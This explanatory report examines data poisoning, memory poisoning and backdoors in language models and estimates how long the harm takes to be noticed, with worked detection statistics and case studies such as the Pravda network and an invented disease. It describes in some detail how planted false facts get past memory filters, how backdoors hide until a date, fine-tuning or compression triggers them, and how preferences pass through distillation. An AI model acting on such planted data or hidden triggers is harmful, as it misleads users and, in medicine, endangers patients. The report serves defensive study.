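Comparing the passages with what the model learned in training worked extremely well for GPT-5.2, but the test questions were about public facts that were probably in its training data. Companies use retrieval largely for information that isn't in that data, such as last week's prices or a patient's test results, so the 4% figure is likely to be too optimistic for those uses.

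For assistants with memory, a program can review each entry before saving it. Prompt injection detectors are a poor substitute. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injected instructions in their planted messages, it caught 85% of those written as commands but only 6% of those written as polite requests or false facts. A filter designed to keep only useful memories let through 84% of the attacks on average.

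They built their own review system in three levels of strictness and report that it greatly reduced the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. At the middle level, a language model gives each proposed entry four scores between 0 and 1. These are for its origin (o), the reliability of the information (r), its type (t) and its likely usefulness (u). The program then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

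V = t(1 − o)

and saves the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V, the measure of danger, is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted email an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in such an email gets V = 0.8 and the program rejects it.

False facts are harder to stop with these rules. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so a false new address in the same email gets V = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential (u = 1) but unreliable (r = 0), U is 0.6 and the program saves it. To catch such entries, the strictest level uses one model to check directly whether an entry could redirect messages and a second model to check the first one's result. The system can also screen entries again when it retrieves them.

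Reviewing entries one at a time can also miss those that seem harmless alone and cause trouble only in combination or when a certain request comes up. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks at the time of saving were much less effective against anything more complex than a plainly false entry.

Users can do some of the checking themselves. Copilot shows its saved memories and lets people delete them, and Microsoft advises looking through them for anything unfamiliar. A short list is easy to review, but an entry listing a website as a trusted source looks much like something the user might have asked the assistant to remember.

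## Why can months or years pass before the harm is noticed?

Six intervals pass between an attacker planting a false record and someone recognising that something is wrong. The table shows each interval for the earlier example of the false dosing advice.

| Interval | In the dosing example | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Planting to collection | A crawler copies the edited pages | How often the crawler returns |
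| Collection to training | A developer trains a model on the copies | How old the dataset is when training starts |
| Training to release | The developer tests the model and sells access to it | Later training stages and safety tests |
| Release to first activation | A doctor asks about a patient with weak kidneys | How rare the subject or trigger is |
| Activation to harm | The patient takes the wrong dose and gets worse | How fast the bad advice does damage |
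| Harm to recognition | Someone works out that the advice was wrong | How many cases there are, and whether anyone compares them |

There is no harm to notice until the patient gets worse, although someone could find the planted record before then. A three-year delay could therefore mean two years before the first wrong dose and one year of wrong doses, or almost three years of wrong doses.

### From planting to release

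Collecting a poisoned web page may take about a month, while a well-timed Wikipedia edit can enter a snapshot within minutes. An organisation that trains on its own records may take longer to use them. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues imagine an attack in which people with scripted symptoms visit a health system's clinics. Their records don't affect the models until the health system retrains them 12 to 18 months later.

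Developers of large commercial models publish a cut-off, the date of the newest data a model learned from. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The release date for GPT-6 Astra, which went to a limited group first, is from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

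| Model | Cut-off | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2–3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | September 2026 | About 6 months (20 for some subjects) |

Most training data are older than the cut-off, so the delay for a planted page will usually be longer than this. Developers may also use the same data more than once. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cut-off for three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If they share a dataset, which Anthropic doesn't say, a single planted page could have reached all three.

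Safety testing can lengthen the wait. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more testing because the model might be able to break into well-protected computer systems. But tests of dangerous abilities are unlikely to uncover a wrong dose.

A model usually stays in service for a year or more. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows a service life of 12 months for Claude Opus 4.1, 14 for Sonnet 4.5 and 25 for Haiku 3, counted from the dates in the models' names. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after 29. Amazon sets its own dates for the Claude models it hosts, so a model can last longer there. A model with published weights has no final retirement date, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

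On these figures, a page planted just before the cut-off could cause its first wrong answer between about two months and almost three years later.

### Dormant behaviour

A poisoned model can be used daily without giving a wrong answer. If the trigger is a made-up word that ordinary users never type, the attacker can choose when the wrong answers start.

A trigger can also be a date. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) lists dates among the triggers used in earlier experiments. A model has no clock, but many applications add the current date to its input, and users mention recent events. An attacker could therefore train a model to behave differently when the input mentions a year that hasn't started yet or an election that is already scheduled. The training data can't contain genuine reports of an event that hasn't happened, so little honest text counteracts the planted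 records. Testers can partly guard against this by repeating their tests with different dates in the input, which is easy to do, but they can't test for every event that might happen.

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used the victim's own fine-tuning as the trigger. They altered small open models to behave normally when downloaded but misbehave after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. To do this, they repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning and adjusted the original weights so that the bad behaviour would appear afterwards. At the same time, they penalised any difference between the altered model's output and a normal model's, which kept the behaviour hidden until the user fine-tuned the model.

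In one test, the bad behaviour was inserting an advertising phrase. The table shows how often it appeared in the models' answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (as downloaded) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical research questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

The general instructions barely activated the behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues expect it to appear only if it doesn't conflict with what the user is training the model to do, which may explain this result.

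In another test, the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the altered version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of them, compared with 4.4% for the original. After fine-tuning, the altered model complied with 55.5% to 94.7%, depending on the fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning also weakened the original's safeguards, raising its compliance to between 11.0% and 42.7%, so a user might mistake the effect of the attack for an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning.

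The attack left some clues. The altered models did worse on most benchmarks, and Phi-2's score on one set of science questions fell from 76.3 to 66.5. Someone who compared the model with the original could have noticed the drop. *Watch your steps* covers only small models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method needs a lot of computing power and that nobody had validated it on models with more than 3 billion weights.

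The same survey describes an attack that takes effect when a user compresses a model to run it on their own machine. Compression rounds each weight to fewer digits, and an attacker can choose weights that are harmless until they are rounded. To catch either kind of attack, an organisation has to test a model both when it arrives and after changing it.

### How other models inherit a fault

A fault can outlast the model that first had it, because developers often start from an existing model's weights. Google DeepMind, for example, built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's documentation for details of the training data. There is no sign of a problem with either model, but a model built from backdoored weights starts with the backdoor too. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions when it shuts down the underlying model, but nobody can shut down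 all the copies of an open model.

A model can also inherit traits from another model's output. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher", usually to get a smaller or cheaper system. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they call subliminal learning.

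Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of this work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student for its favourite animal and compared its answers with those of a student trained on ordinary number sequences.

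The preference often passed to the student. The researchers also tried actors and politicians. In the most extreme result, one student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the ordinary student. Inspecting the data would have done little to reveal the preference. For the panda, a program trained to distinguish the teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

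The effect was uneven, however. One of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost none. In another, Qwen2.5-7B, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Qwen's students also failed to give a proper answer about half the time when asked for a favourite animal, up from about 1%, which a developer might well notice. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

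Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that reproduces the teacher's bias. This happens mostly when both models started from the same weights, which would limit the spread to closely related models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results can't show whether the effect depends on it.

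The effect also occurs with paraphrased text, not only with numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for a certain animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

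Draganov and colleagues developed a version that also crosses between unrelated models. They planted a liking for a person, country or religion in data written by Google's Gemma 3, and it passed to models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. For Ronald Reagan, the success rates in three further models were 6%, 74% and 96%, compared with zero after training on clean data. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. One used a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, and another rewrote every answer. Audits of the finished model sometimes found the planted preference, but did worse when it appeared only after a password.

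This attack needs far more poison than the 250 documents in the earlier study. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of records. A company that sells model-written training data could supply that much, but someone who posts comments on websites couldn't.

In these experiments, models passed on preferences and broad tendencies. The experiments did not test whether a specific false fact, such as a wrong dose, can also pass through unrelated data. A wrong dose could spread more easily through related data, since a developer may train a new model on the old one's medical answers.

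### Why the errors look ordinary

People who see a wrong answer usually have an innocent explanation for it, and that explanation is usually right. Abtahi and colleagues give examples in their hypothetical attacks. A model that misses pneumonia in one ethnic group seems to show a bias that researchers have already documented in health care. An assistant that favours one drug seems to reflect normal differences between doctors. A scheduling program that gives certain surgeons the best operating times may seem to have found a more efficient timetable.

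Staff could also plausibly blame the errors on drift. A model's accuracy changes when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients, so staff expect some decline and may respond by retraining. If the planted records are still in the data, retraining reproduces the fault.

Even without an attacker, an error that looks like normal practice can last for decades. Abtahi and colleagues cite a kidney function formula that factored in race and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022. A bias in a model's weights would be harder to find than one in a public formula.

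How long the harm goes unnoticed also depends on the type of error. If a model wrongly reports a tumour, the next test usually exposes the mistake within days. If it wrongly reports a clear scan, the doctor may order no more tests, and the mistake stays hidden until the patient returns with symptoms. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would therefore prefer to cause missed diagnoses.

### How many cases does it take to notice?

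A doctor who finds one missed tumour can't tell whether the model has become worse, because every model misses some. The hospital needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from bad luck.

Suppose a model normally misses 5% of cancers in a certain group of patients, and poisoning raises this to 10%. The hospital counts how many cancers the model misses and compares the result with the known 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With p₀ as the normal miss rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of cases it needs is approximately

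n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here

n = (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.3)² / 0.05² ≈ 185

A case is a patient in the group who really has cancer. A hospital network that sees 200 cases a year needs 11 months to collect 185, and a hospital that sees 40 a year needs 4.6 years. The other rows of the table show the effect of a smaller or larger change by the attacker.

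| Miss rate after poisoning | Cases needed | Time at 200 cases a year | Time at 40 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | About 1,030 | 5.2 years | 26 years |
| 10% | About 185 | 11 months | 4.6 years |
| 20% | About 26 | 1.6 months | 8 months |

The formula is less accurate for small numbers, and the true figure in the last row is somewhat higher, but a modest attack still takes much longer to detect than a severe one. With 185 cases, the hospital would expect about nine missed cancers normally and 18 or 19 after poisoning. The only evidence of the attack would be the nine or ten extra missed cancers, perhaps spread over several years and among patients treated by different doctors.

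The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital already knows the normal miss rate and is watching the right patients. If the hospital has to measure that rate in a comparison group of the same size, it needs about 435 cases in each group. If it checks 20 groups of patients at once, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. Reducing the overall risk of a false alarm to about 5% raises the original requirement to roughly 330 cases in the affected group, which takes 20 months at 200 a year.

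The hospital also has to learn which scans the model got wrong. If a missed cancer typically takes a year to cause symptoms, that adds about a year to all these times. Even then, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

### Expert estimates

Abtahi and colleagues estimated how long it might take to detect each of their eight hypothetical attacks on health care. They used their own judgement, informed by published experiments, and say none of the scenarios is a documented incident.

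| Hypothetical attack | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program schedules operations to favour certain surgeons | 3–6 months | Medium |
| A model misses pneumonia in certain groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| An assistant gives biased drug recommendations | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A model trained jointly by many hospitals misclassifies rare cancers | More than 1 year | Medium |
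| A vendor sells a poisoned medical model to many hospitals | More than 1 year | Medium |
| A system gives some groups lower priority for intensive care in a crisis | More than 1 year | Low |
| Fake patients plant false histories in medical records | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| A system allocates donor organs unfairly | 3–5 years | Low |

The paper's estimates of the delay are not entirely consistent. The range is commonly 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results section, and often 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusion. For the intensive care attack, the delay is more than a year in the table of scenarios, but according to the text, detection could come 6 to 12 months after the crisis. The authors assumed detection within 12 to 24 months when they projected the harm to patients, so those projections are not independent evidence about the delay.

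The order of the scenarios is more convincing than the exact numbers. Organ allocation comes last because transplant results take years to appear and there are few patients to compare. Surgeons in the United States perform about 40,000 transplants a year, but far fewer involve any one centre and group of patients. For a group with 40 cases a year, the detection formula gives 4.6 years, which is close to the estimate for organs. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 40 cases and the doubled miss rate are assumptions.

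### The delay also costs the attacker

A long delay can also work against the attacker. The material may never reach a model, as with most planted comments. Honest sources may publish more about the same subject before the next training run, weakening the false claim. The application may also look up newer documents that contradict the false claim.

Even a successful backdoor may disappear before anyone triggers it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a trigger comes up at random once every 24 months on average. In a model that stays in service for 14 months, the chance that it ever comes up is

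1 − e^(−14/24) ≈ 0.44

If derived models keep the backdoor in use for 48 months in total, the chance rises to

1 − e^(−48/24) ≈ 0.86

So whether later models inherit the backdoor also matters to the attacker. But the attacker usually can't choose which models will be built on the poisoned one, or check whether the backdoor survived in them.

The delay also makes an attack hard to time. Someone who wants to influence an election in November can't rely on a page that might enter a model the following spring. A slow attack suits attackers without a deadline, such as a company that wants a lasting preference for its brand. It also suits anyone who can keep trying after many failures, which is easy when false articles cost so little to generate.

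### Ways to notice sooner

Outcome monitoring is the most direct way to shorten the delay. A hospital records what the model recommended, finds out later what happened to the patient, and compares error rates across groups. This can reveal a fault whether it came from poisoning, bias or drift, so staff don't have to suspect an attack first. However, following up patients whom the model classified as healthy is expensive.

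Hospitals can also pool their results. Five hospitals with 40 cases a year each would have 200 between them, which would cut the wait in the first calculation from 4.6 years to 11 months. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same model and count errors in the same way, and privacy rules can make it difficult.

Testing a model on old cases is often faster. If a hospital keeps 185 past scans from a group of patients, with confirmed diagnoses, it can run a new model on all of them in a day and compare the miss rate with the known 5%. Collecting those scans may take years for a small group, but the hospital has to do it only once. The test would probably reveal a general increase in missed cancers, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger.

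An organisation can compare two versions of a model without confirmed diagnoses, at least to find the cases worth checking. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the old and the new model before switching. This advice is meant to prevent software problems, but the same comparison could show that the new version treats one group differently. Customers can run both models only while the old one is available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. After retirement, requests to the model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. An organisation that saves the old model's answers can still compare them with the new model's later.

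Two versions may share a fault, though, especially if the developer built one on the other. Models from different vendors are less likely to share one, but they may have learned from the same web pages or from each other's output. They also disagree for reasons unrelated to poisoning, as people do. Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement among radiologists at about 3% to 5% of cases, even on expert panels.

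Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which would run several different models on each patient and look for unusual patterns of disagreement. If one vendor's model suddenly differed from the others, mostly for one group of patients, staff would investigate that model. If all the current models agreed but differed from older versions, a real change in medicine would be a more likely explanation. The researchers describe these designs as theoretical and unvalidated, and they have yet to establish how many false alarms the system would raise or what it would cost to run.

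## How long did known cases take to surface?

Known cases have taken from a few hours to several decades to surface. Few of them are proven attacks, so the table also includes deliberate tests, propaganda that may have been aimed at AI, and innocent errors.

| Case | Planted or published | First known effect on output | Recognised | Deliberate? | Layer | How firm is the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
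| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | 2016 | Within hours | Within 16 hours | Yes | Data | Firm that users caused it |
| Hot dog web page | February 2026 | Same month | Same month | Yes, as a test | Application | Firm |
| "Bixonimania", an invented disease | Early 2024 | 2024 or later | By the people who planted it | Yes, as a test | Data or application | Firm, except for the layer |
| Jailbreak collection and DeepSeek R1 | Unknown | January 2025 | January 2025 | Unclear | Data, if the claim is right | Weak |
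| Pravda network | From 2022 | By early 2025 | Network exposed February 2024, effect on chatbots reported March 2025 | Propaganda, but its aim is disputed | Mostly application | Firm that chatbots cite it, disputed why |
| Russian "biolabs" article | January 2023 | In a model with a December 2023 cut-off | April 2026 | Propaganda, not known to be aimed at AI | Data | Fairly firm |
| Fake celebrity videos in Armenia | March 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Fakes, not known to be aimed at AI | Unknown | Weak |
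| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | 1950s papers, digitised later | 2020 | 2025 | No | Data | Fairly firm |
| Race adjustment in kidney estimates | Decades before 2022 | At once | Removed in 2022 | No attacker | A formula, not a trained model | Certain |

### Tay and two deliberate tests

It isn't clear how many of Tay's offensive messages it had learned from users and how many it repeated because someone told it to. Only the learned ones would count as poisoning.

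In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one web page could mislead a chatbot. A page on Germain's own website named Germain the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist, and AI systems repeated this to users. Scientific American interviewed Germain about the result in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Developers need months to train and release a model, so the chatbots must have found the page through web search. The page also had almost no competition because hardly anyone else writes about journalists who eat hot dogs.

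Companies can do the same thing for profit. Germain cites a study that found that when people ask ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, about 44% of its answers cite a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. On a search page, a reader can see that the praise comes from the company's own site, but a chatbot's summary can hide this.

The invented disease, "bixonimania", was a more careful test. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a team that included Almira Osmanovic Thunström began circulating information about it in early 2024. They published two blog posts and put two reports on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review. The reports contained jokes that an attentive reader should have caught, such as a lead author whose surname translates roughly as "loser". Chatbots still started to describe the disease as real.

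The team made up the word "bixonimania", so a chatbot that describes it as a real disease must have got it from the planted material or from something that repeated it. It's less clear whether the chatbots learned it in training or looked it up, and the difference affects how long the error will last. The preprint server has taken both reports down, which should eventually remove them from search results but won't change a model that has already trained on them.

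These tests show that false material can appear in an AI's answer, but they don't measure how long a victim would take to notice, because Germain and Osmanovic Thunström knew which false claim to look for.

### The DeepSeek claim

In *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator described what they called a real-world case of data poisoning. Pliny, who uses a pseudonym, publishes a collection of jailbreaks on GitHub, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The two reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work, even without internet access, and concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the collection.

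That is possible, but the evidence is weak. They did not inspect DeepSeek's training data, and they report no comparison with a similar prompt that named an invented person. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media, or the prompt might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. They also don't show that anyone put the collection online to influence training, and people publish jailbreaks mainly for other people to use.

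Figueroa and Pliny also say that the poison took about six months to show up. This figure comes from an online discussion in July 2024, where a participant predicted that planted material would take about that long to reach new models. The R1 finding followed in late January 2025, so six months is the time from the prediction to the finding. They don't say when the text went online, so nobody can calculate the real delay from their account. Both also had an interest in the result, since Figueroa's company, 0DIN, sells AI security tools and Pliny owns the collection.

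### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, the largest and most disputed real case, is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the number of sites at 150. EUvsDisinfo reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024.

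The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza (2025), but few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the likely audience was AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model). A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

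Other researchers soon challenged that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, with four copies of each chatbot in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to back up a falsehood.

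Four larger or more specialised audits followed in 2026. In July the think tank Demos published an analysis of about 3,000 answers from five models, using claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a different Russian propaganda outfit; InternetUA summarised the analysis. In August NPR, the US public radio network, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the detailed results.

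In October the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, tested two models on the hardest possible questions, those about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). One question was whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, which it had not. By contrast, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes a December study in which Greene and Shapiro used 6,000 questions drawn from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

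| Audit | Source of the questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the story | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from another Russian outfit | Supporting or amplifying a claim | About 17% |
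| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 false stories from three countries | Failing to challenge the story | 7% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating a claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Narratives that the Kremlin is pushing | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |

Most of this disagreement comes from the questions and the counting. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. As a share of all answers, that is

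0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34% for Mistral

0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20% for Claude

These are still the worst results of 2026, which is expected because the questions were chosen for their lack of good sources. When asked about the village eight times, Mistral sometimes found no evidence that Russia had taken it and sometimes stated as fact that Russia had.

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions. The criticism is fair because the result of a 15-story audit depends heavily on which stories the auditors pick. Better models may explain some of the later results, but they can't explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%, since those two tests took place within weeks of each other. Greene and Shapiro's figure is probably the best guide for someone asking an ordinary question about the war, and it was even lower for questions that did not come from propaganda.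 GDI's figures are more relevant to an analyst checking an obscure local claim.

### Deliberate seeding or a lack of better sources?

A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most of the Pravda citations to such gaps. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow prompts and 20 from equally narrow prompts that the researchers wrote. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if seeding had worked, the citations should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

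This pattern doesn't clearly favor either explanation. Planted material has the most influence, in both training and retrieval, where little reliable material competes with it, so a successful seeding campaign would also show up mainly in answers about obscure subjects. Both explanations can apply to the same answer if the network invents a story that no one else covers and the chatbot's search then finds only the network's version. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose.

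Some evidence suggests that better coverage helps. Abu-Fadel describes work by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no fact-checker had. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of stories fact-checkers choose.

In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a data void (a lack of reliable material on a subject) can't explain the pattern.

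But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the answers were generally factual. The share did not rise before the election, as it might have in a coordinated campaign. The most likely explanation is that the assistants' search tools pick from whatever is prominent in Russian, much of which belongs to the Russian state.

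Blocking known sites may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. With the list, those sites turned up in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30 without it. About the same number of answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of 34), possibly because other sites had copied the claims, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

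### Has Pravda reached the models' weights?

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they can't show whether a model learned anything from Pravda in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, looked at Common Crawl, a source of training data. Common Crawl had 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

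The earlier count suggests that the false answers NewsGuard collected in early 2025 came mostly from web search. Models in use then had trained on older data, collected when Common Crawl held almost nothing from the English site. But AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may have collected more. The 40,000 pages could have entered training sets for models released in 2026, in which case they would have affected model weights at least two years after Viginum exposed the network.

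DFRLab could not test for that effect because the model it used was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that produces a chatbot. DFRLab gave it the start of an article and checked whether it could complete the article from memory.

DFRLab did get a clear result for an older piece of propaganda. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. Given the article's opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. DFRLab reported this in April 2026, more than three years after publication. But the model may simply have memorised the text, which doesn't show that it would tell a user the story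 is true. DFRLab also had no evidence that RT wrote the article with AI in mind.

Results for other propaganda were mixed. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text because it loads only when a browser runs a script. But Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases that load without a script, and the model reproduced one of these almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN publicising a documentary about the Iraq War. DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. Its results are too uneven to support that much confidence, although a model could absorb a claim without memorising any article that contains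 it.

Some developers are filtering training data without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. They believed they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

### Evidence of intent

At least one Russian organisation has planned to influence chatbots, whether or not the Pravda network was built to do so. In June 2026 Bloomberg described leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian firm separate from the network's operators. beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* quotes Bloomberg's description of "Project 2026", a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would shape how people and chatbots understand politics. Zaikova, of the Ukrainian outlet Babel, adds that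 the 73 documents run from 2023 to 2026 and that some of the reference sites were meant for Armenia. The files are good evidence of what the agency wanted, but they can't show that the plan worked.

A later case in Armenia shows how hard it is to link intent to effect. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock stars criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers debunked them. In September, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised Pashinyan. The chatbots answered yes in 11 of 24 replies (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026).

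The videos may not have caused the chatbots' replies, so the six months between them may not be the time that poisoning took. One reply named a different musician, Serj Tankian, as the best example, and the journalists could find no such criticism from him. A chatbot may well have generated such a claim without the videos, because it is plausible that a famous artist would criticise a prominent politician. To link the replies to the videos, someone would have to show that the chatbots gave different answers before March or drew on pages about the videos.

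### Errors that nobody planted

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that arose when software digitising scientific papers from the 1950s joined words that did not belong together. The phrase reappeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, according to the AI Incident Database. The later uses were probably mistranslations of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, notes that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

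Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals before a Russian chemist noticed it. By 2025 it was in 22 papers.

A team at Queensland University of Technology then tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the 1950s papers to continue. Gizmodo reports that the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. The earliest model to do so was GPT-3, from 2020. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* adds that the phrase probably reached the models through Common Crawl.

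The error was in widely used models for about five years before anyone reported it. This is one of the best-documented delays for a fault in training data, and it involved a phrase that any microscopist should recognise as nonsense. A false dose could last longer because it looks like any other number, but it can also hurt someone directly, which a silly phrase in a paper does not, and that gives people a reason to investigate.

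The kidney formula that Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues cite harmed Black patients by delaying their transplant evaluations. For decades, it adjusted their results upwards, which made their kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result.

This error isn't a poisoning case, because no attacker planted it and no model learned it. The adjustment was also public, and doctors who used it believed it made the estimate more accurate. The long delay was in recognising it as a mistake and agreeing to drop it. With a poisoned model, someone would have to find the fault in the weights before that work could begin.

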